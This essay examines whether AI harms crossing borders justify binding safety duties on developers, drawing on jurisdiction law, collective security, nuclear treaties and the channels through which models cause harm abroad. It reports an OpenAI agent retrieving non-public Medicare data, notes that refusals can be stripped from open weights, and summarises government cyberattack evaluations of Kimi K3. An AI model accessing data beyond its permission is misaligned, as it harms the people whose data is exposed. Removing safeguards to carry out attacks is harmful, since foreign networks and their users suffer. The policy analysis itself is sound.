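# Whether AI harms that cross borders justify binding safety duties on developers beyond national jurisdiction

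## The question and the steps of the argument

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). When an AI system from one country harms people in another, does the fact that the harm crossed a border justify binding safety duties on the company behind the system? If so, who may impose them?

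Governments and scholars applied the idea that damage which spreads creates shared duties to wars, weapons and nuclear accidents long before writers on AI governance took it up. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, asks whether countries can simply regulate AI within their own borders and answers "no, not effectively". Its reasons are that no country has a monopoly on development, the risks are global, and governments that fear falling behind will hesitate to regulate strictly on their own. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, likewise argues that purely national responses are inadequate because the gravest AI risks cross borders. These inferences may be sound, but they pass quickly over several steps, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

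The question matters most to countries that build no leading models themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, and that each jurisdiction it examines "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

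### The technology and the harm

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, as quoted by Schwab and colleagues, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is trained on a large amount of data, shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The developer is the organisation that trains such a model and decides how to test, secure and release it. A hospital that builds an appointment chatbot on someone else's model is not a developer in this sense, although it may have duties of its own.

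Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and cannot recall the copies afterward. Others keep the weights on their own computers or a host's and let users send requests to the model through an interface called an API. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser, with little human direction of each step.

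Transboundary harm is harm to people in one country from an activity carried out in, or controlled from, another. The two countries need not share a border. This definition follows the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. It calls the country where the activity takes place, or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it, the "State of origin". For AI, a more useful term is home state, the country where the developer is based or does its main work. The two are usually the same country, but a company can have its head office in one country and train its models in a data centre in another. Where jurisdictions compete, the Commission gives priority to the state on whose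 territory the activity happens. An affected state is a country where people suffer the harm or may suffer it.

A harm that crosses borders can be small. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because its chatbot ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, a transboundary harm with one victim. Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss, and some laws set their own threshold in deaths or dollars. Tran instead defines catastrophic cases as those whose consequences would exceed the capacities of any single state. That definition is perhaps too convenient for an argument about international duties, because it makes national action inadequate by definition, whereas a definition by scale leaves open whether one country could cope.

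An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that produced it. A neighbour who lies awake during a party bears one, and so does a person abroad whose risk rises because a developer saved money on security.

International law already has a rule for dangerous activities with effects abroad, the no-harm rule. It requires a state to take care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm to other states. The standard of conduct is due diligence, which means reasonable efforts in proportion to the risk. The International Law Commission is explicit that due diligence does not guarantee a result, so a state that did everything it reasonably could has met the standard even if harm occurs.

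### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide a state's legal power into three parts because different rules govern each, and much confusion about "regulating foreign AI companies" comes from treating the three as one. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the division from the American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise areas of law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply law to them, mainly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance.

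A speeding tourist shows the difference. France may set a speed limit that binds everyone on its roads, including a visitor from Brazil (prescription). If the visitor breaks it, a French court may hear the case (adjudication), and French police may stop the car and collect the fine while the visitor is still in France (enforcement). Once the visitor is back in Brazil, the rule and the judgment still stand, but French officers cannot collect the fine there. They need Brazil's help, or property that the visitor left in France.

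Under the Restatement that Ryngaert discusses, a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. The usual connections are territory, nationality, the state's security, and a few offences that all states have an interest in suppressing. Ryngaert objects that the test gives too little guidance on how strong a territorial link must be. He asks whether a payment in dollars that merely clears through an American bank account gives the United States a genuine connection to the underlying deal. The same doubt arises when a developer's only link to a country is that somebody there downloaded a file.

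### What an extraterritorial duty can mean

An extraterritorial duty is a legal duty that covers conduct, or the effects of conduct, outside the territory of the state that imposes it. Ordinary law contains many such duties. Global NAPs' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction*, a guide for people who work on business and human rights, cites states' jurisdiction over their citizens overseas and their power to prosecute piracy wherever it was committed. Applied to AI developers, the term covers three different arrangements.

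In one, the home state makes its own developers protect people abroad. It might forbid a company to release a model anywhere before testing it for dangerous capabilities. The company would do the testing at home, under home law, and people abroad would benefit. The commentary to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights calls such rules "domestic measures with extraterritorial implications", and Global NAPs gives reporting requirements on parent companies as an example. The same commentary, as reproduced in Shift's *PILLAR 1*, states that international law does not generally prohibit home states from regulating what their companies do abroad, provided they have a recognised jurisdictional basis. This permission does not by itself oblige states to regulate.

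In another arrangement, an affected state applies its own law to a foreign developer. Australia, for example, might require safety tests from any company whose model Australians can use, wherever the company is based. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, published in 1987, recognises that a state may, subject to further limits, legislate for its nationals outside its territory and for foreign conduct "that has or is intended to have substantial effect within its territory".

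Alternatively, states can agree on common duties, and each can enforce them against the developers within its reach. According to the United Nations commentary, basing legislation with effects abroad on a multilateral agreement can make it both appear and be more reasonable.

The home state can act against the company's offices, staff and bank accounts, but the foreigners whom the duty would protect do not vote there. The affected state has a strong reason to act but may find no company assets to seize. An agreement between states could combine the home state's power with the affected state's motive, provided that the countries with the leading developers sign it. A person can therefore consistently favour one kind of extraterritorial duty and reject the others. For example, someone who objects to Australia ruling on what happens in California can still accept California doing so.

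### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument from the spread of harm to binding duties needs six premises.

1. The harm spreads: an AI system that a developer builds in one country can harm people in others.
2. Those exposed cannot protect themselves adequately alone.
3. The developer can reduce the risk at reasonable cost.
4. Whoever can prevent grave harm to others at reasonable cost owes them that care.
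5. National law, left to itself, will not secure that care.
6. Some authority may rightfully impose the duty, and can enforce it.

If all six steps are true, they justify binding safety duties that protect people beyond the developer's home state. The first four alone establish a moral duty, and the last two are needed to make that duty law.

Spread establishes premise 1 and nothing else. It is a fact about where damage lands, and a great many things land abroad without anyone owing anything for them. A carmaker that builds a better car costs workers in other countries their jobs. The International Law Commission, whose whole subject is harm across borders, accepts that states constantly affect one another in the course of lawful activities and treats those effects as tolerable so long as they stay below the level of "significant". Even above that level, its articles give the affected state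 a right to take part in managing the risk and withhold a veto over the activity. So someone who has proved that AI harms cross borders, even conclusively, has five premises still to defend. (How they cross, and which crossings people have actually observed, is the subject of "How AI harms cross borders through weights, APIs and agents".)

Premise 2 depends on what "adequately" means. A country that can repair its software, block a service or prosecute the local user already has some protection, and if that protection were good and cheap, there would be less reason to bind developers abroad. How adequate it is probably differs by route, because a government can block an API more easily than it can remove a file from every computer that holds a copy. The same section on weights, APIs and agents tests this premise.

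Premise 3 claims that effective precautions exist and that they are worth their cost. The simplest test of the second claim compares a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents. If a precaution lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *Δp*, it saves *Δp × L* on average, and its cost is reasonable if it is less than that. In an invented example, lowering the probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points saves $100 million on average, so $50 million would be a reasonable cost. The International Law Commission also measures risk by probability and magnitude together, so its articles cover both a small chance of disaster and a large chance of lesser but still significant harm. For advanced AI, nobody can estimate *Δp* or *L* with much confidence. Tran describes both the probability and the severity of AI risks as indeterminate. A critic can say that a duty to take "reasonable"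 precautions has little content under such uncertainty, and a supporter can reply that some precautions are cheap enough to pass the test on almost any estimate. The section "What developers could be required to do, and what their home states now require" covers which precautions those might be.

Premise 4 is the main moral claim in the argument, and it does not mention borders. If it is true, a developer in San Francisco owes care to a stranger in Perth for the same reason that it owes care to a stranger in Oakland. The spread of harm across borders then shows who is owed this duty but does not create it. The most serious challenge to the premise is that much of the feared harm would come through someone who misuses a model, and we do not usually hold a knife-maker responsible for a stabbing. Whether AI developers are more like knife-makers or like someone who leaves a store of explosives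 unlocked depends partly on what they can foresee and control. "How the spread of war and weapons came to ground shared security duties" looks at how earlier arguments got from shared danger to shared obligation, and "What states owe each other under international law" examines the version of premise 4 that governments have accepted for themselves.

A regulator who cares only about residents of the home state would count only the part of *L* that falls on them, which might make premise 5 true. But the premise can fail even then. A developer that fixes a dangerous flaw for its American users has often fixed it for foreigners too, because the same model serves them all. Two of CeSIA's three reasons bear on this premise: the fear of falling behind, and the lack of a monopoly, which means that one country's strict rules don't affect developers elsewhere. The section "Why national regulators may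 give foreign victims too little protection" covers how far these pressures outweigh the protection that foreigners get from such shared fixes.

Premise 6 concerns both a state's right to bind a foreign developer and its power to do so. A state may have a genuine connection to the developer's conduct but no means of making the developer obey. Anton Leicht, a critic whose position Schwab and colleagues summarise, argues that the conditions that used to make extraterritorial technology regulation work no longer hold, and that countries without leading developers should concentrate on how AI is used within their borders. Leicht could accept premises 1 to 4 and still raise this objection, which is to the enforcement half of premise 6. The sections "How an affected country can bind a foreign developer" and "Common duties by agreement between states" cover both halves. "Who pays when the victims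 are abroad" covers harm that no duty prevented.

### Whose duty, and of what kind

The word "duty" changes meaning between premise 4 and premise 6. A moral duty binds the developer whether or not any law exists, and the person it protects can complain if the developer ignores it, though they may not be able to do so in court. The no-harm rule is a legal duty of states. The International Law Commission's central article requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm in other countries, and the Commission counts adopting and implementing national legislation among those measures. A company acquires a legal duty when a legislature, a regulator or a court imposes one.

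Suppose a developer releases a model with no safety testing, and criminals use it to shut down hospitals in another country. The developer may have wronged the patients. If its home state made no reasonable effort to control such releases, that state may have breached its duty to the patients' country, whose government can then press a claim against it. Yet the developer may have broken no law and had no legal duty to the patients or their government, because its home state never passed a law against such releases and the patients' country never passed one that applied to developers abroad.

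## How the spread of war and weapons came to ground shared security duties

Long before AI models existed, philosophers and diplomats argued that the spread of harm across borders creates duties. In *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on how states could end war, Kant wrote that the peoples of the earth had grown so close that "a violation of rights in one place is felt throughout the world". Yet the law of world citizenship he proposed was limited to hospitality, the right of a peaceful stranger to arrive in a foreign country without meeting hostility. It did not oblige anyone to help foreigners in their own countries.

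Kant makes his stronger argument in a footnote. He thought that people who live near each other without a common law injure each other even before anyone attacks, because each is a standing threat to the rest. He concluded that all who "can reciprocally influence each other must stand under some civil constitution", whether or not they have done any harm. Applied to states, the principle seems to call for a world government, and Kant granted that this was correct in theory. But states did not want one, and he held that they had outgrown compulsion by others because each already had a lawful constitution at home. He settled for a league with no power over its members.

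In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, governments treated war as a duel, and neighbours tried to isolate the fighters and keep the struggle local, according to *Collective Security Reexamined*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2013. Governments knew that wars could spread, but that fact is compatible with either containment or shared security duties, and they chose containment.

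The First World War discredited the idea that countries could stay safe by keeping out of other countries' wars. The victors founded the League of Nations in 1919, and Article 11 of its Covenant made any war or threat of war "a matter of concern to the whole League", whether or not it immediately affected a member. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was treated as having committed an act of war against all the others, which had to cut off trade and finance with it at once.

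Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister for most of the 1930s, supplied the slogan "Peace is indivisible", which PIR Center's *Security across the Eurasian Space*, a chapter from a Russian security institute, quotes from his January 1935 speech to the League's Council. His reasons were strategic, since fighting that began beyond the Soviet frontier could still threaten the Soviet Union, as he had told Soviet legislators in *Litvinov before the Central Executive Committee* (1933). By March 1936 Hitler was offering neighbours non-aggression pacts one at a time. Litvinov objected in his speech on the *German Denunciation of the Treaty of Locarno* (1936) that each signatory would have to stand aside while Germany attacked somebody else, so the pacts would make only the aggressor safer.

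### The step from spread to duty

The argument for collective security, the system the League of Nations attempted, is roughly that an attack on one state endangers the rest. None of them can stop a strong aggressor alone, but together they can, losing much less than they would in the war they prevent. Each therefore owes its share of the common effort.

The argument also requires that somebody can decide an attack has taken place and get the members to respond, and that a state able to help can count on others to help too. The League was weak here because most Council decisions required the agreement of every member present, and the Council could only recommend what forces each government should contribute.

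The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave the Security Council the power to determine, under Article 39, whether a threat to the peace exists and to decide what measures to take. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter bars the United Nations from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace. The Council therefore has the legal authority to bind a state against its will, but each of the five permanent members can veto a decision, and governments never concluded the agreements that were to put troops at the Council's disposal.

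Article 8 of the League Covenant also addressed private arms manufacturers. League members agreed that private manufacture of weapons was "open to grave objections" and asked the Council to advise on how to prevent its evil effects, but the article put no duty on any manufacturer. Weapons law had no general rule for private actors until eighty-five years later.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

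The first attempt at nuclear control was a 1946 proposal by the United States, Britain and Canada for an international body to control everything from raw materials to power plants (Chesterman, 2021, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*). The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower instead proposed that countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up pursuing the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, grew out of that offer.

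The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 wrote the bargain into law. Its preamble opens with how far the harm would spread, citing "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not pass them on, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to make or acquire such weapons, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy.

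Safeguards are the checks that make the second promise credible. A state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. They mainly look for the disappearance of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the Security Council. The system had a major weakness because inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it.

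The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a broader prohibition, but it has no inspectors and almost no other means of checking compliance. No party may develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article IV extends this to companies by requiring each state to prohibit and prevent the same conduct by anyone within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992. Negotiators spent a decade on a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, takes that collapse as a reason to start early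 on verification for AI, though it is at least as good a reason to expect the work to be slow.

### Resolution 1540, step by step

These treaties apply to governments, but private suppliers can also spread weapons technology. The extent of this became clear in early 2004, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad through a network of businessmen and workshops. One workshop, in Malaysia, had made centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Malaysian police accepted that the company had not known what the parts were for, and Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports at the time.

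The Security Council answered in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It works in six steps.

1. The Council affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security, and acted under Chapter VII. That made its decisions binding on every UN member, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
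2. It defined a non-state actor as a person or entity that acts without the lawful authority of any state in the activities concerned. The definition covers companies as well as terrorists.
3. It forbade states to support non-state actors that try to obtain or use these weapons.
4. It required each state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, transferring or using them, and from assisting or financing such attempts.
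5. It required controls on legitimate business too. States must make sure that people who handle dangerous materials account for them and guard them, and must police borders and exports, with penalties for violations.
6. It set up a committee of the Council to which states report what they have done. Countries that lack the expertise can ask others for help.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, puts no duty directly on companies. Firms in Malaysia came under one when the Malaysian parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010. This is the closest precedent for reaching AI developers through states. The resolution requires every state to legislate, so a supplier cannot escape by moving to a country that has not signed the relevant treaties. Each state enforces its own law against the people and property within its reach, so the UN does not need to send inspectors.

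The system is weak where it relies on governments' good faith. The Council never defined "appropriate effective", the committee cannot punish anyone, and the resolution attaches no automatic penalty to a state that does little. Nearly all states have filed at least one report, but this is little evidence that their export officers can recognize a centrifuge part.

The resolution is also open to an objection of principle, because a Council of fifteen members was making general law for every state without a treaty that states could ratify or refuse. India complained at the time that this would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. The Council's defenders can reply that a treaty would have taken years and left gaps for traffickers to exploit, and that the resolution passed unanimously with Pakistan on the Council. That is a good argument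 in an emergency, but a much weaker one for regulating a technology whose uses are mostly lawful.

The Council could legally do the same for AI if it found a threat to the peace. The political obstacle is that the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, both have a veto. The Council also had an easy moral case in 2004, because no government defends the private ownership of nuclear bombs, whereas many governments want their companies to build powerful AI models. Resolution 1540 probably applies to a developer only if the developer knowingly helps somebody make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or holds technology that its home state has put on a control list because it could help make them.

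### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident is a closer parallel to a developer losing control of an AI system than A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology are, because Khan's customers wanted weapons and nobody at Chernobyl intended any harm.

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The explosion and a fire that burned for about ten days threw radioactive material high into the air, and the wind carried it over much of Europe. Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the workers' town beside the plant, on the afternoon of 27 April but told foreign governments nothing about the accident.

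On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. The staff first suspected their own reactor, but then other places in Sweden reported raised readings. The mix of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor accident, and the winds to a source in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow but got no confirmation. At about nine that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion, a Soviet newsreader announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

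About thirty workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident, and thousands of people who were children in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia at the time later developed thyroid cancer. Farther away, the damage was mostly economic. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths across Europe range from thousands to tens of thousands, depending on assumptions about the effects of very low radiation doses.

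Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident exactly five months after the explosion. It applies when an accident at a state's facility, or at that of a company under its jurisdiction or control, may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety abroad. The state must then "forthwith" tell the countries that may suffer, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and exactly where. It must follow up with what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. The convention does not require anyone to run a reactor safely, and it leaves the state where the accident happened to judge first whether the release is serious enough to report. (Compensation for the victims is the business of separate liability treaties.)

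The safety duty took eight years and came in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator effectively separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Parties must ensure that the licence holder, often a company, meets its "prime responsibility" for safety. They must also prepare for emergencies, give neighbours the information they need for their own emergency plans, and consult them about new sites if asked. These requirements are sensible, and for AI the convention is a useful model of how a duty of states can become a duty of operators.

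Enforcement is very weak. Every three years each government reports on its own plants, and the others read the report and ask questions at a meeting whose debates are confidential. There are no compulsory inspections and no penalties. A country that cannot make a plant safe should close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when setting the date. Ukraine ran the last reactor at Chernobyl until December 2000. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on preventing long-term contamination beyond the plant. In 2015 the parties rejected it and adopted a non-binding declaration.

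After the Chernobyl disaster plainly crossed borders, states quickly promised to tell each other about accidents, but they were slower to make safety commitments and did so on terms they found acceptable. Even the duty to notify owes much to the fact that other countries can detect radiation themselves, as Sweden did. Chesterman warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. If he is right, a similar convention for AI would depend much more on the home state's honesty.

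### Free riders, exceptions and pretexts

When states face a shared danger, each has reason to want action but also to leave it to others. Suppose fifty states can each spend 10 units on resisting an aggressor, and each contribution makes every state better off by 1 unit. If all contribute, each spends 10 and gets back 50. But a state gets back only 1 from its own 10, so each does best if the other forty-nine contribute and it does not. A duty to contribute is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if states expect others to comply.

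When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, for example, Litvinov's own country, the Soviet Union, stayed out of the international response. Litvinov explained in 1933 that his government had doubted the other states' sincerity and, above all, had not wanted an armed conflict with Japan. In August 1939, after Stalin had dismissed him, the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany of just the kind he had condemned.

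A weapons trafficker needs only one lax country, so controls in forty-nine diligent states may achieve little if the fiftieth has none. This is why UN Security Council Resolution 1540 had to bind every state. AI has the same problem wherever one developer could undo the others' precautions by releasing dangerous model weights.

Enforcement has also been selective. When Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in 1935, the League's sanctions left out oil. De Valera (1936), in *Speech by Eamon de Valera at the League of Nations Assembly*, noted that over fifty nations had pledged to protect one another's independence and were now confessing that they could do "nothing effective". According to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, explained at a party dinner that week that the sanctions had worked too slowly and that further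 pressure might well have meant war. In September 1938, Litvinov (1938), in *Litvinov to the League of Nations*, observed that delegates discussing the League's annual report spoke mainly of what the League had not done.

American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* says that large powers have always kept "some escape hatch". One is the veto, which Russia used in February 2022 to block a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. A duty can still exist when a state escapes it, just as stealing is still forbidden when a thief goes unpunished. But these exemptions weaken the premise about authority and give smaller states a decent reason to ask why they should be bound first.

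The Non-Proliferation Treaty is explicitly unequal. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons because they tested one before its cutoff date, and more than half a century later all five still have them. India, which stayed outside the treaty and tested anyway, obtained an exemption from the main nuclear exporters' trade rules in 2008. Yet nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. Alliances and cost explain part of the difference, so it isn't all due to the treaty. Still, an unfair agreement that most countries accept can protect people better than a fair one that powerful countries refuse. Ryan stresses that the treaty and its safeguards were built for rivals as well as friends, and criticises plans for a coalition of democracies to make AI rules, arguing that the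 dangers would extend beyond its members.

The objection that should worry supporters most is that governments can use the argument as a pretext. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on European security between the Cold War blocs, introduced the principle of "indivisible security", which *Indivisible Security and Collective Security Concepts* describes as still ambiguous. *From Stalin to Putin* traces the Russian version of the principle back to Litvinov's slogan. In that version, which PIR Center's chapter defends, no state may strengthen its own security at the expense of another's, and NATO broke this rule by expanding. Russia used the principle to justify its military build-up around Ukraine before the invasion. But the 1975 Act also gave states the right to choose their alliances, as an article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, points out. *UK reaffirms indivisibility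 of Helsinki principles amid ongoing Russian aggression in Ukraine*, a statement by the British diplomat Ford, likewise ties indivisible security to sovereignty and territorial integrity.

Litvinov had argued that because war spreads, a state should help other countries when they are attacked. The later argument also starts from spread, but concludes that a state may forbid another country's defence arrangements. A government could argue the same way about a foreign AI laboratory and use the argument to justify sabotage. The best protection is to have someone other than the state that wants to act decide whether there is a danger, as the IAEA's inspectors do at their best.

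### Fissile material, pathogens and model weights

Whether weapons law is a good guide for AI depends on why it worked, and much of its success came from the physical properties of what states were trying to control.

| | Fissile material (plutonium, highly enriched uranium) | Dangerous pathogens | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Impossible; each kilogram needs a reactor or an enrichment plant | Easy with a sample and skill; laboratories can build some viruses from published sequences | Exact copies in minutes to hours, at almost no cost |
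| Detectability | Good at plants; accounts and measurements reveal losses | Poor; a small laboratory looks like any other | Very poor for a copy; better for training, which needs large data centres |
| Civilian use | Power, research and medicine; most power reactors use fuel unfit for a bomb | Vaccines, diagnosis and basic research | Nearly all use is civilian, often with the same model |
| Number of holders | Nine states with weapons; a few dozen countries with significant civilian nuclear programmes | Many laboratories; officially only two for smallpox | A few developers for the most capable closed models; anyone for open ones |

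The analogy with weapons is strongest before a model is released. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and few organisations can do it, so a government can find the sites and put duties on the people who run them. A well-guarded closed model is also a little like plutonium in a vault. At that stage, Resolution 1540's method of requiring national laws on security, accounting and transfer could work.

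Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for material, and this method fails for model weights because they can be copied. If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, an inspector can find that it is missing, and the total amount has not grown. A thief who takes model weights leaves the original in place and can make a thousand copies the same day. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so there is no restricted stock to account for. Pathogens are a better comparison because they also multiply, but a pathogen still requires a laboratory, skilled people and some luck, while weights require only a suitable computer.

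The table understates the difficulty posed by civilian use. Nuclear law can draw a line by measuring enrichment, because power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. AI models have no comparable measure. The Biological Weapons Convention faces the same problem and prohibits activities according to their purpose, which is flexible but very hard to verify. A model that helps a chemist find a flaw in a vaccine may help someone else make a poison, and the developer often cannot tell which of them is using it.

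The small number of developers with a given capability is an advantage that may not last. Chesterman recalls that in 1975 biologists could gather most of the world's leading researchers at Asilomar, California, to agree on limits for gene-splicing. Almost all of them worked at public institutions and trusted one another to keep to a moratorium. He doubts that a meeting could do the same for AI, because the field is scattered and competitive. States that want to use the weapons precedents therefore have most to gain from duties that take effect while few developers have a given capability and none has released the weights.

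## How AI harms cross borders through weights, APIs and agents

An AI system can do harm abroad without anything physical leaving the developer's country, unlike the fallout from Chernobyl or the centrifuge parts that A. Q. Khan's network shipped. A copy of the model, an answer to a request, or a command from an agent to a foreign computer may cross the border instead. The four channels for such harm differ in who can still stop it and for how long.

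| Channel | What crosses the border | Who can stop it, and until when | Can anyone reverse it? | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The model itself, as a file | The developer and its home state, until release | No | Perhaps a record of downloads, but none of private use |
| Stolen or copied weights | The same file, or an imitation of the model | The developer's security staff, until the copy leaves | Hardly ever | Signs of the theft, if anyone notices it |
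| API access | Requests and answers; the model stays put | The developer or host, at any time | Access, yes; the damage, often not | Accounts and requests, in the developer's records |
| Agents on foreign systems | Commands to other people's computers | Whoever runs the agent, during the run | The run, yes; nobody can unread data | The victim's logs show the actions but seldom the model |

### Published weights

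A company that keeps a model on its own computers can monitor misuse, repair safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Anyone can then remove the model's trained refusals, share copies and run them without monitoring. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to a new task. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its open-weight models for the Chinese military.

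The last chance to prevent misuse by this route therefore comes before release, when other countries can do little. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Neither body had the power to delay a Chinese company's release. Moonshot then published the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

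The assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) rests on two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, well below the leading American models but above the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

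The other test simulates a company network of about twenty machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

These gaps probably overstate an attacker's disadvantage in using Kimi K3. The institutes tested the closed models with safeguards off to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and a weaker model that cooperates may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. However, the simulated network was an easy target. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its designers had deliberately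 built in a route through it, and the evaluators gave the model initial access. They concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

UK AISI also estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same cyber skills as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The latest estimate, in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, is six to seven months as of 16 October 2026. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

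If the gap between open and closed models holds, in about half a year anyone will be able to download a free model, without the safeguards, that can do whatever a closed model can do to a foreign network today. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI had seen, and UK AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them.

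Not everyone who can download a model for free can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they total 1.4 terabytes, which would take about three hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Running the model, however, takes a rack of specialised chips, which many users would have to rent. The rental company could refuse a customer or report them, so some control remains after the weights are published. That control is weak because an attacker can rent in whichever country has the loosest checks on customers.

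It is also hard to trace how a model was used. In *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, Poireault (2026) reported in July that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to run cyberattacks on Asian organisations. DeepSeek sells access to its models through an API but also publishes their weights, and it would have no record of what someone did with a private copy. Knowing which model the attacker used therefore does not show whether DeepSeek could have stopped the attacks.

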